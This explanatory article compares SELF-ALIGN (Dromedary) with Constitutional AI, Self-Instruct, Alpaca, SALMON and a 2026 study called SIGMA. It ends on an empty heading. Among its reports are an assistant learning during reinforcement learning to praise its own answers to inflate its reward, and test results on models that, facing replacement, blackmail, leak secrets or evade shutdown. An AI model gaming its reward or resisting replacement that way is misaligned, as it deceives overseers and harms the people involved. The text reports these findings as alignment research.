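# SELF-ALIGN compared with Constitutional AI, Self-Instruct and Alpaca

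## How SELF-ALIGN turns a base model into an assistant

SELF-ALIGN is a method for turning a language model that only predicts text into an assistant that answers questions. It needs very little human labelling and no existing assistant to copy from. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, May 2023) introduced the method and tried it on LLaMA-65b, a Meta model with 65 billion parameters, to produce an assistant called Dromedary. In outline, the model answers a large number of questions with sixteen written principles in its prompt, and the researchers then train it on those answers without the principles.

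Like SELF-ALIGN, Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) works from written principles, but its model uses them to criticise and revise answers it has already given. Self-Instruct (2022) has a model write its own training tasks. Alpaca, a 2023 Stanford project, trained a LLaMA model on answers from text-davinci-003, a stronger commercial model from OpenAI.

### Base models and the usual routes to an assistant

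A base model is trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Its training text includes encyclopaedia articles, forum threads and computer code, so it learns many facts and styles of writing. This training does not specifically teach it to answer questions. Given "What is the capital of Peru?", it may continue with "Lima" or with more quiz questions, because web pages contain both.

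Fine-tuning continues the training on a chosen set of examples. If those examples pair questions with good answers, the model becomes more likely to answer questions. In-context learning steers a base model with less compute, by placing a few worked examples, called exemplars, in the prompt for the model to imitate. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the effect lasts only while the exemplars stay in the prompt, and they take up room there every time.

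By 2023, most leading assistants came from fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first write example answers for the fine-tuning. Other people then compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to produce answers that score well. OpenAI built InstructGPT and its successor ChatGPT this way.

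Distillation avoids most of that labour by training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model called the teacher. Alpaca and Vicuna are both examples. Vicuna is a chatbot trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT.

### The problem Sun and colleagues set themselves

Sun and colleagues objected to relying on either human annotation or distillation. Human annotation is expensive, and they also worry about its quality, diversity, consistency and biases. In their account, distillation still depends on human annotation, even though it looks cheap, because the teacher became a good assistant through large-scale human labelling. They wanted a method that would work where access to an aligned model is "unfeasible or unfavorable". The title therefore says "from scratch", which here means starting from a base model that has had neither fine-tuning nor RLHF, not training a network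 from nothing. Their headline figure is fewer than 300 lines of human-written material.

The paper has eight authors. Zhiqing Sun of Carnegie Mellon University is first and Chuang Gan, of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, is last; the other six come from the same three institutions. It appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later in 2023. Language-model alignment is something of a side topic for Gan, whose own page places his research between computer vision, AI, cognitive science and robotics. That page mentions Dromedary in one line of news and does not compare it with rival methods, so the comparative claims are best read as the co-authors' joint position. The same team, again with Gan last, repeated the diagnosis that autumn. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) names dependence on high-quality human annotation as a significant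 limitation of the standard pipeline and adds that consistent demonstrations are hard to obtain for intricate tasks.

### Writing the queries

In SELF-ALIGN, the base model writes most of the prompts it answers. The larger share comes from Self-Instruct, in which a model extends a pool of 175 hand-written seed prompts. LLaMA-65b produced 267,597 synthetic queries this way.

Sun and colleagues then added a variant they call Topic-Guided Red-Teaming Self-Instruct. Red-teaming means probing a system for failures, and they used this variant to collect queries that a fixed model is likely to get wrong. They listed 20 types of question, each with a sample topic and a sample question. One type requires knowledge of future events, such as "Who will win the presidential election in 2028?" Others require real-time information, legal expertise or facts about a random person.

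To generate more queries, the base model first proposes ten topics for a given question type, each a noun phrase of at most three words. The researchers remove duplicates, then give the model twenty pairs of topic and question type as hints and ask for twenty instructions that a machine learning model cannot answer or will answer with wrong facts. This added 99,121 queries, for a total of 366,718, none of which yet has an answer meant for use.

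### Answering with the principles in view

The next stage, principle-driven self-alignment, supplies the answers. The base model reads a long prompt made of the principles, five exemplars and one new query, and continues the text. These are the sixteen principles, in paraphrase:

1. Ethical: steer users away from illegal, immoral or harmful topics.
2. Informative: give accurate, relevant and up-to-date information.
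3. Helpful: be positive, interesting and engaging.
4. Question assessment: check that a question is valid and ethical before answering it.
5. Reasoning: reason rigorously and defensibly.
6. Multi-aspect: add relevant detail so as to cover several aspects in depth.
7. Candor: admit it when the information is missing from the model's knowledge.
8. Knowledge recitation: for something a source such as Wikipedia covers, recite the related paragraphs.
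9. Static: the model cannot provide real-time information.
10. Clarification: ask for more when a question is ambiguous or incomplete.
11. Numerical sensitivity: interpret and use the user's numbers accurately.
12. Dated knowledge: the model's information stops in 2021 and may be inaccurate.
13. Step-by-step: present the justification before the answer.
14. Balanced perspectives: on controversial topics, present extensive arguments from both sides.
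15. Creative: the model can write poems, stories, code, summaries, translations and more.
16. Operational: attempt any task that a computer could carry out.

Few of the sixteen principles are moral rules. Most concern the quality of an answer, and several (static, dated knowledge, creative) describe the assistant itself. The researchers brainstormed the list, borrowing from Constitutional AI, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot and research on prompting. They call the list exploratory and think a wider group of stakeholders should redo it. They did not test adding or removing single principles, which they left for future work, so their results don't show which principles matter.

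The five exemplars are short conversations about the president in 2025, a private individual named Sun, a program to sort a list, the weather, and the alpaca's family. In each, before replying, the assistant writes "internal thoughts" in which it assesses the query and names the principles that apply. The base model chooses the principles for a new query by continuing this pattern, without a human or a separate program.

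When asked "who is the president of the US in 2025?", the assistant first notes in its internal thoughts that the question is about 2025 but its knowledge ends in 2021, and cites the principles helpful (3), candor (7) and dated knowledge (12). It therefore declines to predict, says that Joe Biden was president when its knowledge ended, and refers the user to a current source.

Sun and colleagues wrote that exchange by hand as a pattern for the model to copy. The model itself wrote a similar answer about the characters in "the 2023 season of Stranger Things". In its internal thoughts, it classifies the season as a future event and cites only the dated knowledge rule. Its reply then follows the president exemplar almost phrase for phrase, so the model picked up the exemplar's wording as well as its rule. The wording doesn't quite fit, because after the line "However, I can give you the following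 information", the model says only that it has no information.

The model can also name a principle without following it. In another example selected for the paper, a user asks for a paragraph about "your family situation". The model cites clarification (10), which tells it to ask for more detail, but its reply explains that it is an AI and has no family, without asking for any detail. Across the whole data set, though, the choice of rules looks sensible. Replies to ordinary Self-Instruct queries relied heavily on the reasoning, step-by-step and creative rules, while replies to red-teaming queries relied more on knowledge recitation and balanced perspectives.

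The principles and exemplars fill about 1,800 tokens, so SELF-ALIGN caps each output at 256 tokens. To save space, it uses the name "Watson" for the assistant in the prompt because it takes fewer tokens than "Dromedary", then swaps the names afterwards.

### Principle engraving

Prompting a base model with 1,800 tokens of instructions before every query is clumsy. Principle engraving, the third stage, trains the effect of those instructions into the model's weights. Sun and colleagues first discarded low-quality responses, about 29% of the total, which left 258,878 pairs of query and answer. They then removed the principles, exemplars and internal thoughts from each remaining example and fine-tuned the original LLaMA-65b on the pairs.

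If the president question were one of these pairs, the training example would contain only the question and the final reply about the 2021 cut-off. It would leave out the text of the principles and the line citing principles 3, 7 and 12, so the model has to learn to produce that reply from the question alone.

A short fixed header remains, which gives the assistant's name, describes it as helpful, ethical and reliable, dates its training data to September 2021 and includes a sample self-introduction. SELF-ALIGN also mixes in 910 adapted question-and-answer pairs from the Vicuna project to teach the model to identify itself correctly.

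The training used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added beside them. In this case, the matrices were added only to the attention layers. The model went through the data once, in about 335 steps of 768 examples each.

### The training objective

Sun and colleagues describe the procedure in words, and it translates into symbols without much trouble. Let p be the base model, P the principles, E the exemplars and x a query. The answering stage samples internal thoughts t and an answer y from the base model:

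(t, y) ~ p( · | P, E, x)

Let q be the model in training, which starts as a copy of p. Principle engraving adjusts the weights of q to

maximise Σ log q(y | x)

where the sum runs over all the pairs (x, y) that survived the filter. For an answer of n tokens, log q(y | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities that q gives to each token of y, given x and the tokens before it. (Strictly, x includes the fixed header, which is the same for every query.) P, E and t appear in the sampling step and nowhere in the objective.

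The model can learn from its own output because it generates the answers with the principles in its prompt and is then trained to give them without that prompt. Let r(y | x) be the probability that the prompted base model gives answer y to query x, summed over all the internal thoughts that might have come first. Leaving the filter aside, maximising the objective over many samples amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from r to q, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The ideal student therefore answers a bare query exactly as the base model answers it with the principles in its prompt. Training a model to behave without a prompt as it behaved with one is called context distillation.

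As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that when LLaMA-65b is given only the question about 2025, it has a 5% chance of stating its 2021 cut-off, and otherwise produces guesses, further questions or assorted web text. Suppose that adding the principles and exemplars to the prompt raises the chance to 90%. Most of the sampled answers then state the cut-off, and training on them raises the chance from 5% towards 90% even without the principles and exemplars, so a rare reply becomes the usual one.

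SELF-ALIGN changes the base model's behaviour without adding knowledge, because the base model generated every answer in the training set. A fact that the model cannot produce when prompted with the principles will appear there only by a lucky guess. The training objective does not check whether answers are true, so if a false answer passes the filter, training reinforces it just as it would a true one. Training changes how the model uses the knowledge it already has, making it more likely to decline a request, hedge, or give reasons before its answer.

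The prompt mainly shapes the model's behaviour, but it also includes a few facts about the assistant, such as its knowledge cut-off date and its lack of live data. Fine-tuning trains both into the model's weights.

Sun and colleagues report that the engraved model outperforms the prompted base model on alignment benchmarks. The objective would not predict this, since a perfect copy of r could only equal r. They tentatively suggest that training directly on the prompted model's answers generalises. The filter may also have helped, because it removes bad answers that the prompted model would still give. Their results tables have no row for LLaMA-65b prompted with the principles, so they don't show how large the advantage is.

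### Verbose cloning

In preliminary tests, the engraved model's answers were too short, and it sometimes recited a Wikipedia passage without addressing the question. Both faults plausibly come from the previous stages, since the answers it learned from were capped at 256 tokens and principle 8 explicitly asks for recitation.

The last stage, verbose cloning, repeats engraving with a different prompt. Sun and colleagues prompted the engraved model with a new description of itself as "Dromedary (extensive)", a version that specialises in long, thorough and well-organised responses. The model answered the synthetic queries again, now with up to 512 tokens per answer, and produced 358,777 longer answers. They then removed the description and fine-tuned on the results. In symbols, the engraved model replaces p in the sampling step, and the verbose prompt replaces P and E.

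Fine-tuning at this stage started again from the original LLaMA-65b. The engraved model served only as a teacher, and the final Dromedary does not use its weights. The engraved model had trained on answers that the base model wrote with the sixteen principles in its prompt, but Dromedary trained only on the engraved model's longer answers.

SELF-ALIGN also reverses the usual order of training. The usual pipeline teaches a model to follow instructions, then uses RLHF to make it safer and more reliable. SELF-ALIGN works on harmlessness and reliability first, then on fuller, more helpful answers. Sun and colleagues leave open which order is better. The process runs only once, so the finished assistant does not write a better set of answers for another round. *I-SHEEP*, a 2025 iterative method from another group, therefore classes Dromedary as "one-time" alignment and treats it as the first pass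 of its own cycle.

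## Where the principles enter: before the answer, after it, or in the reward

SELF-ALIGN shows the model its principles before it answers. Constitutional AI applies its principles later, first to revise answers the model has already written and then to decide which of two answers should get the higher reward.

### Constitutional AI step by step

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They started from a model trained with RLHF only for helpfulness, so it tended to go along with harmful requests.

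In the supervised half of the method, this helpful model answers a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer. It then follows a prewritten instruction to point out what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and a matching instruction to rewrite the answer without those faults. Each pair of instructions counts as one principle. Every prompt goes through four rounds of critique and rewriting, and each round after the first works on the latest rewrite. Bai and colleagues wrote sixteen principles, many of them close in meaning, and drew one at random for each round. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a rewrite, or the reverse, so the researchers added worked examples of both to the prompt.

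They then fine-tuned a base model on the rewrites from all four rounds. To keep it helpful, they mixed in the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests. In the notation used above for SELF-ALIGN, let h be the helpful model, y₀ its first answer, k the principle drawn and c the critique. One round is then

c ~ h( · | x, y₀, k), followed by y₁ ~ h( · | x, y₀, k, c)

and the fine-tuning maximises Σ log q(y | x) over the rewritten answers. Principle engraving has the same objective, so at this stage the two methods differ only in how they produce the answers.

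The critiques may matter less than they appear to. When Bai and colleagues skipped them and asked directly for a rewrite, the harmlessness scores of their large models hardly changed. Many critiques were inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewrites were still generally less harmful than the first answers. The researchers kept the critiques because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. The number of principles had no significant effect on harmlessness scores either, though the researchers expected a longer list to produce more varied answers.

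The second half replaces human judgements of harm with AI feedback. The fine-tuned model generates two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model, usually a plain base model, receives the conversation, the two answers labelled A and B, and one principle drawn from a second list of sixteen. One of these principles is to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The feedback model doesn't have to explain its choice. The researchers take the probabilities it assigns to A and B and rescale them to add up to one. For example, if it assigned 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, the label would be 75% for A and 25% for B.

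The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and on human choices about helpfulness, then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to score well on it. Graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers had to limit them to between 40% and 60% to keep the assistant from learning extreme responses.

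Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than assistants trained on human labels for harm. The test instructions favored this assistant somewhat, because Bai and colleagues told the workers to prefer an answer that engages with the question over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The older human labels had probably rewarded evasion.

### One harmful request in both methods

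Bai and colleagues print all four rounds for the question "How can I steal from a grocery store without getting caught?" The helpful model first recommends going at busy hours and taking small items such as candy and gum. In its first critique, it objects that this is practical advice for committing a crime. In its first rewrite, it advises against theft and suggests food banks and assistance programmes for someone who can't afford groceries.

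The later rounds change little. The second critique describes the answer as perfect, and the rewrite adds a few words. The third critique is that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which it already did. The fourth is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, presumably because the principle drawn for that round mentioned them, so the last rewrite leaves out the law and says that stealing is wrong and hurts people. If this question were in the training set, all four rewrites would go into the fine-tuning data. In the second half of the method, the fine-tuned model would generate two new answers to the question, and the feedback model's preference between them would help train the reward model.

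SELF-ALIGN has no harmful draft to correct. The question would come at the end of its long prompt. None of the prompt's exemplars shows a harmful request, so the base model has to infer that the ethical rule (1) and perhaps question assessment (4) apply. It would name these rules in its internal thoughts before answering, and principle engraving would keep only the question and the answer.

Sun and colleagues asked the finished Dromedary the same question. It declined to explain how to steal, offered "the following advice" instead, and listed seven points, including that theft is a crime, can lead to jail, harms the shop's employees and raises prices for others. The disclaimer, the offer of something else and the numbered list all follow the exemplars about the president and the weather. The model seems to have learned the form of a refusal from questions it couldn't answer and applied it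 to a harmful one.

Neither final answer helps the thief. Unlike Dromedary's list, the Constitutional AI rewrites also address a possible reason for the question. But this comparison uses only one example from each team, and it sets a finished assistant's answer against another method's training material, so it is more useful for illustrating the procedures than for ranking them.

### The differences that Sun and colleagues claim

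Sun and colleagues contrast the methods by when the rules apply, what kind of model each needs to start with, and how many rules each can use.

The SELF-ALIGN paper argues that its model decides which rules to follow and then answers, while Constitutional AI picks a rule to scrutinise an answer that already exists. This is accurate, and the contrast is even sharper than the paper makes it, because Constitutional AI draws the rule at random instead of having the model choose it. This is how an answer about shoplifting came to be judged by its effect on young children. SELF-ALIGN's model can also choose badly, but it has all sixteen rules in its context while it writes. The advantage of checking afterwards is that the model can respond to a fault in the draft that would have been hard to predict from the request. Neither method trains the finished assistant to look up its rules when it answers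 a user, so the difference in timing applies only while the training data is being made.

Sun and colleagues also say that self-critique "necessitates RLHF warm-up", whereas SELF-ALIGN starts from scratch. This is true of Bai and colleagues' experiment, in which a helpful RLHF model wrote the first answers, the critiques and the rewrites. A base model would struggle with an instruction such as "please rewrite the assistant response". But "necessitates" is too strong, because Bai and colleagues say the method can start from any model trained to follow instructions. They also expected that starting from a base model with extensive prompting could eventually remove the need for human feedback, but left that for later work. The AI feedback half of Constitutional AI depends less on RLHF, because a base model can already choose between A and B.

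SELF-ALIGN can use only a limited number of rules, because they must all fit in the context window with the exemplars, the query and the answer. LLaMA-65b's window holds about 2,000 tokens, and the rules and exemplars take up most of that, so the list could hardly have grown. Constitutional AI needs room for only one principle at a time, so its list can be longer. Sun and colleagues note that Anthropic's assistant Claude already used at least 58 rules in 2023. However, using one principle at a time means that the model never weighs one rule against another within a single round.

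Prompt length was much more limited in 2023 than it is now. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts the constitution that Anthropic released in January 2026 at over 35,000 tokens, about seventeen times LLaMA-65b's context window. Many current models can fit a document of that length in a single prompt, although processing it again for every training answer takes computing time.

Anthropic's current practice no longer falls clearly on one side of this contrast. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the constitution directly in training, both to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. Before its release, a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of the text, which was not in the model's prompt, and Anthropic confirmed that the document was part of training. SELF-ALIGN has no step that would teach a model to recite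 its principles, because it trains the model on the answers without the principles.

### Harmlessness first or helpfulness first

Constitutional AI makes a helpful model harmless, so it takes its aims in the opposite order from SELF-ALIGN.

In either order, the later training can undermine the earlier aim. In Constitutional AI, successive rewrites scored better on harmlessness but worse on helpfulness, so Bai and colleagues mixed ordinary helpful answers into the fine-tuning data. In SELF-ALIGN, verbose cloning could undo the caution learned earlier. Dromedary scored 0.91 on the harmlessness questions of HHH Eval, a multiple-choice test, both before and after that stage, so by this measure the caution survived. However, the model only picks the better of two given answers in this test, so the score doesn't show what it would write itself.

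The description "harmlessness first" is also slightly oversimplified, because few of SELF-ALIGN's principles are moral rules and its first pass already addresses both harmlessness and helpfulness.

### SALMON puts the principles in the reward

Five months after SELF-ALIGN, the same team added AI feedback, which the original method lacked. In *SALMON*, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-70b with an improved version of SELF-ALIGN, then trained it further with reinforcement learning to produce Dromedary-2. As in Constitutional AI, a model compares two answers under a written principle. In SALMON, the fine-tuned model judges its own answers, and the principles cover helpfulness and honesty as well as harm. The model can therefore learn to be more helpful at this stage, without starting from a separate model already trained to be helpful with RLHF.

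The larger change is in the reward model. In Constitutional AI, the principles influence the labels, but the reward model takes only a prompt and an answer as input, so its score can be written R(x, y). If the principles turn out to be flawed, the researchers have to produce new labels and train a new reward model. For example, when Bai and colleagues trained for too long, their assistant began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts, and one of their remedies was to rewrite the principles.

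SALMON's reward model takes the principles as input along with the prompt and answer, so its score is R(x, y, K), where K is the set of principles currently in force. To train it to use K, Sun and colleagues paired each principle with an opposite. For each comparison, they sampled a few principles, reversed some of them, and took the label from the principle with the strongest preference.

In an invented example, the ethical principle favours answer A by 2 points and the concise principle favours answer B by 0.5. When both apply, A wins. If the ethical principle is reversed, B wins by 2 points. The question and answers are the same in both cases, so a reward model that ignored the principles could not get both right.

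During reinforcement learning, the assistant q is trained to maximise the average of

R(x, y, K) − β · KL(q ‖ q₀)

where q₀ is the model before this stage, and the second term is a penalty, scaled by β, for drifting too far from it. Sun and colleagues draw three principles at random for each prompt. They raise the odds of the ethical one for red-teaming prompts and of one about consistent reasoning for reasoning problems, which brings back a little of SELF-ALIGN's matching of rules to queries, except that the researchers now set the odds.

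Researchers can also add rules during reinforcement learning. In early runs, the assistant learned to praise its own answers, which raised its score without improving the answers. Sun and colleagues added a rule against self-praise and kept the same reward model. In ordinary RLHF, fixing this kind of problem usually means collecting new human comparisons.

MT-Bench is a set of two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 marks out of ten. Dromedary-2 scored 6.91 with SELF-ALIGN alone and 7.37 after reinforcement learning. LLaMA-2-Chat-70b, which Meta built from the same base model with extensive RLHF, scored 6.88, about the same as Dromedary-2 before reinforcement learning. Most of Dromedary-2's gain came in the second turn, where its score rose from 6.34 to 6.96, passing LLaMA-2-Chat's 6.73.

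These scores support adding AI feedback to SELF-ALIGN. They are weaker evidence on whether the reward model needs to be given principles, because the comparison includes no Dromedary-2 trained with an ordinary reward model. The reinforcement learning stage also added 7,500 mathematics prompts and separate bonuses for length and for answering in the user's language. GPT-4 did all the scoring, and the team left human evaluation for later.

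### A comparison on a 2026 model

None of these experiments applies the rules before and after the answer on the same starting model. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar et al., 2026), a study from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, comes closer. It cites Constitutional AI, SELF-ALIGN and SALMON as earlier work on training models from written principles, and compares several recipes on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-27B.

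SIGMA has the model write both its training tasks and its answers. Working from a written specification of good behaviour, the model creates pairs of dilemmas that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether someone has given proper authorisation, and writes a marking scheme for each dilemma. It then answers every dilemma sixteen times with the specification in its context. For fine-tuning, SIGMA keeps the highest-scoring answer among those that fully satisfy the specification.

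Deliberative Alignment, a rival recipe from OpenAI, trains a model to reason about a safety specification. In the fine-tuning version that Zhang and colleagues built, the model answers each prompt once, with the specification in its context and an instruction to cite the relevant parts. They then train the model on the results without the specification. This is the closest of their recipes to SELF-ALIGN, but SELF-ALIGN deletes the internal thoughts t and maximises log q(y | x), while Deliberative Alignment keeps the reasoning in the training data and maximises log q(t, y | x), so the finished model learns to reason about the rules before it answers.

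In Zhang and colleagues' test of the Constitutional AI recipe, the model first answers without the specification, then criticises its reasoning and answer against the specification and revises both. They tested only this supervised half, without the AI feedback and reinforcement learning that improved harmlessness most in the original experiments.

They scored the fine-tuned models on several tests. AgentHarm measures how far a model carries out harmful requests that involve using tools, and how well it completes similar harmless tasks. Agentic Misalignment makes the model an email agent that is about to be replaced, and measures how often it blackmails someone, leaks secrets or lets someone die. InstrumentalEval tests for power-seeking behaviour such as evading shutdown.

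| Recipe (fine-tuning only) | AgentHarm, harmful tasks (lower is better) | AgentHarm, harmless tasks (higher is better) | Agentic Misalignment (lower is better) | InstrumentalEval (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.6 | 76.6 | 79.1 | 56.6 |
| Constitutional AI, supervised half | 26.0 | 78.3 | 35.3 | 50.0 |
| Deliberative Alignment | 15.5 | 71.8 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| SIGMA | 14.8 | 76.7 | 3.8 | 19.7 |

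The rows for Constitutional AI and Deliberative Alignment are the most useful here, because Zhang and colleagues used the same prompts, starting model and training settings for both. Showing the specification before the answer worked much better on Agentic Misalignment and InstrumentalEval. In the leaking scenario, the Constitutional AI model misbehaved in 40.3% of runs and the Deliberative Alignment model in 2.7%, but in the blackmail scenario the rates were 22.3% and 30.0%, with overlapping margins of error. The Constitutional AI model also did better on AgentHarm's harmless tasks, though the margins overlap there too.

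SIGMA's further lead over Deliberative Alignment is weak evidence about when to show the rules, since both show them before the answer. SIGMA trains on more carefully built prompts and keeps the best of sixteen answers.

How far the result applies to SELF-ALIGN is less certain. Qwen 3.6-27B had already been post-trained as an assistant that reasons before it answers, so the experiment doesn't show what a base model could do. The reasoning that SELF-ALIGN discards also seems to matter a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues switched off reasoning in the fine-tuned SIGMA model, its Agentic Misalignment score rose from 3.8 to 38.4. That was still well below the starting model's 84.0 without reasoning, so part of the improvement didn't depend on the model reasoning before it answered. But SIGMA trained the model on reasoning as well as answers, and a model trained on answers alone might do better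 without reasoning.

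## Who writes the answers, and how much outside help each method uses

Every method in this comparison trains a model on a large set of answers, but the methods differ in who writes them. In Self-Instruct, the model being trained writes its own answers, and in Alpaca a stronger model writes them. SELF-ALIGN generates prompts much as Self-Instruct does, then has the base model answer them, guided by the sixteen principles.

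### Self-Instruct

In *SELF-INSTRUCT*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) wanted to teach a base model to follow instructions without paying people to write a large training set. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each an instruction with one worked example. GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters, wrote the rest of the training set.

To get new instructions, Self-Instruct showed GPT-3 eight from its pool, six written by people and two that GPT-3 had produced earlier, and let it continue the list. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each new instruction. For a translation task, the input would be a sentence and the answer its translation. For classification tasks, GPT-3 wrote the label first and then an input to match, because when it wrote the inputs first, they tended to all have the same label. When the task was to spot grammar errors, for instance, it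 usually wrote grammatical sentences.

Wang and colleagues discarded an instruction if its wording was too close to one already in the pool, or if it mentioned things a language model couldn't handle, such as pictures. They also threw out examples that gave different answers to the same input. They added the remaining tasks to the pool for the next round. They ended up with 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples, and fine-tuned the same GPT-3 on them.

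None of these filters checks whether an answer is right. One of the researchers reviewed 200 random examples and found that 92% of the instructions made sense, but only 58% of the answers were correct. Training on the data still raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 unfamiliar tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a benchmark that measures how far the wording of an answer overlaps with a reference answer. An early version of InstructGPT, which was trained on human-written answers, scored 40.8. Before this training, GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point, so much of the 33-point gain probably came from learning what an answer looks like, which even examples with wrong answers can teach.

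### Alpaca

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) kept Self-Instruct's 175 seed tasks and the idea of extending them, but used text-davinci-003 to write both the new instructions and the answers. The other changes listed in Stanford's code repository were a new prompt, twenty instructions per request, no separate treatment of classification tasks and only one example per instruction. Most of these made the process cheaper. Generating the 52,000 examples cost less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7b on them took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

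The five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The result surprised Taori and colleagues, who cautioned that the test was limited in scale and diversity. They also noticed that Alpaca seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city stopped being the capital in 1974.

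Self-Instruct trained GPT-3 on answers that it could already write when given the right prompt. Alpaca turned this self-training into distillation by training LLaMA-7b on answers from a model that OpenAI had already made into an assistant with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. SELF-ALIGN followed Alpaca's version of the Self-Instruct procedure to generate its queries, but LLaMA-65b wrote both the queries and the answers. SELF-ALIGN is therefore closer to Self-Instruct than to Alpaca, although its prompt also describes what a good answer should be like.

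### Counting the inputs

The table counts what each method needed beyond the text used to train its base model.

| Method | Human-written items | Human preference labels | Material from outside models or assistant projects | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 175 seed tasks | None | None | GPT-3, a base model |
| Alpaca | The same 175 seed tasks | None directly | 52,000 instructions and answers from text-davinci-003 | LLaMA-7b, a base model |
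| Constitutional AI | 32 principles, 42,496 harmful prompts, 135,296 ordinary prompts | 135,296 on helpfulness, none on harm | None | Anthropic's own base model, plus a version trained with RLHF to be helpful |
| SELF-ALIGN (Dromedary) | 195 seed prompts, 16 principles, 5 exemplars | None | 910 adapted identity examples from the Vicuna project | LLaMA-65b, a base model |
| SALMON (Dromedary-2) | 31 principles, 6 exemplars, about 150,000 prompts from public data sets | 160,000 from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data | One exemplar from Vicuna's code; the answers that people compared in HH-RLHF | LLaMA-2-70b, a base model |

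Constitutional AI needs few human labels for harm, but it still uses many for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues trained their reward model on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and 182,831 model-generated comparisons of harmlessness.

Sun and colleagues contrast SELF-ALIGN's "fewer than 300 lines of annotations" with the "at least 50K human/teacher annotations" behind systems such as InstructGPT and Alpaca. The second figure combines human work with machine output. All 52,000 of Alpaca's examples came from text-davinci-003, and people wrote only the 175 seed tasks. SELF-ALIGN uses prompts from the same 175 tasks and adds 41 items of its own, so Alpaca needed slightly less human effort. If machine-written answers count as annotations, Dromedary's final round of training used 358,777.

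The main difference between SELF-ALIGN and Alpaca is that Alpaca learns from the answers of a teacher model, text-davinci-003, while SELF-ALIGN's model writes its own. It is fair to object that distillation inherits the teacher's human labelling, although Sun and colleagues' table has only a question mark for how much labelling went into text-davinci-003. But this is an argument for independence from a teacher, which Self-Instruct already had with 175 seed tasks. The table mentions Self-Instruct only as a technique and doesn't give it a row.

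The contrast with InstructGPT is better supported, although the team's own figures for InstructGPT vary. The SELF-ALIGN paper gives 77,000 annotations. In *SALMON*, Sun and colleagues count 12,725 human-written answers and 33,207 human preferences, about 46,000 in total. The other 31,000 in the first figure are probably prompts that OpenAI used in reinforcement learning without a human answer or label. Both figures are far above SELF-ALIGN's 300. If prompts alone count as annotations for InstructGPT, they should also count for Dromedary-2.

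### Inputs outside the headline figures

Counting each of Dromedary's 910 identity examples as an annotation would bring its total above 1,000. These examples teach the model little more than its name and origin, so leaving them out of the headline total makes little practical difference. Sun and colleagues also put two sample conversations in Dromedary's prompt when they tested it on open-ended questions, because this improved its answers.

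Dromedary-2 borrowed much more, taking its prompts from existing collections instead of writing its own. Its fine-tuning used 90,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT, and 40,000 from OpenOrca, which collects prompts from older research data sets. Another 10,000 came from Dolly, a set written by Databricks employees, and 10,000 from the volunteer project OpenAssistant. Sun and colleagues kept only the user's first message from each conversation, so Dromedary-2 did not learn from ChatGPT's replies. It did benefit from a large sample of what people ask an assistant, which Self-Instruct has to approximate from 175 seeds.

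The sixth exemplar came directly from FastChat, the code behind Vicuna. It shows an answer that opens with an overview, goes into specifics and closes with a summary. The project's own description, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Dromedary*, confirms this exemplar and the four sources of prompts. It also says the new prompt worked well enough for the team to drop verbose cloning.

The largest omission is the preference data. SALMON's comparison table lists zero preference annotations for Dromedary-2, but according to the same paper, the first stage of training the reward model used 160,000 human preferences from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic data set, and another 160,000 from Stanford's SHP data set, which the team describes as synthetic. HH-RLHF includes human judgements of harm, which Constitutional AI was designed to avoid, and the answers that people judged came from Anthropic's models.

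The zero is defensible if it means that the team collected no new preferences. The table's figure for LLaMA-2-Chat, about 1.4 million, also covers only preferences that Meta newly collected. The abstract's description of the method as using "only a small set of human-defined principles" is harder to defend.

Sun and colleagues tested several judges on held-out comparisons from HH-RLHF. Before reinforcement learning, Dromedary-2 matched the human choice of the less harmful answer 54.3% of the time, barely better than chance. A reward model trained only on the two borrowed data sets matched it 70.3% of the time, and the finished reward model, given principles about harm, 71.2%. On helpfulness, the figures were 68.4%, 71.8% and 72.1%. The two reward models had an advantage because they were trained on data from the same source. Even so, most of the finished reward model's ability to recognise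 harm, at least as Anthropic's crowdworkers saw it, appears to come from the borrowed preferences and not from the principles. The paper does not report results for a Dromedary-2 trained without those preferences, so their effect on the finished assistant is unknown.

### Results without a teacher

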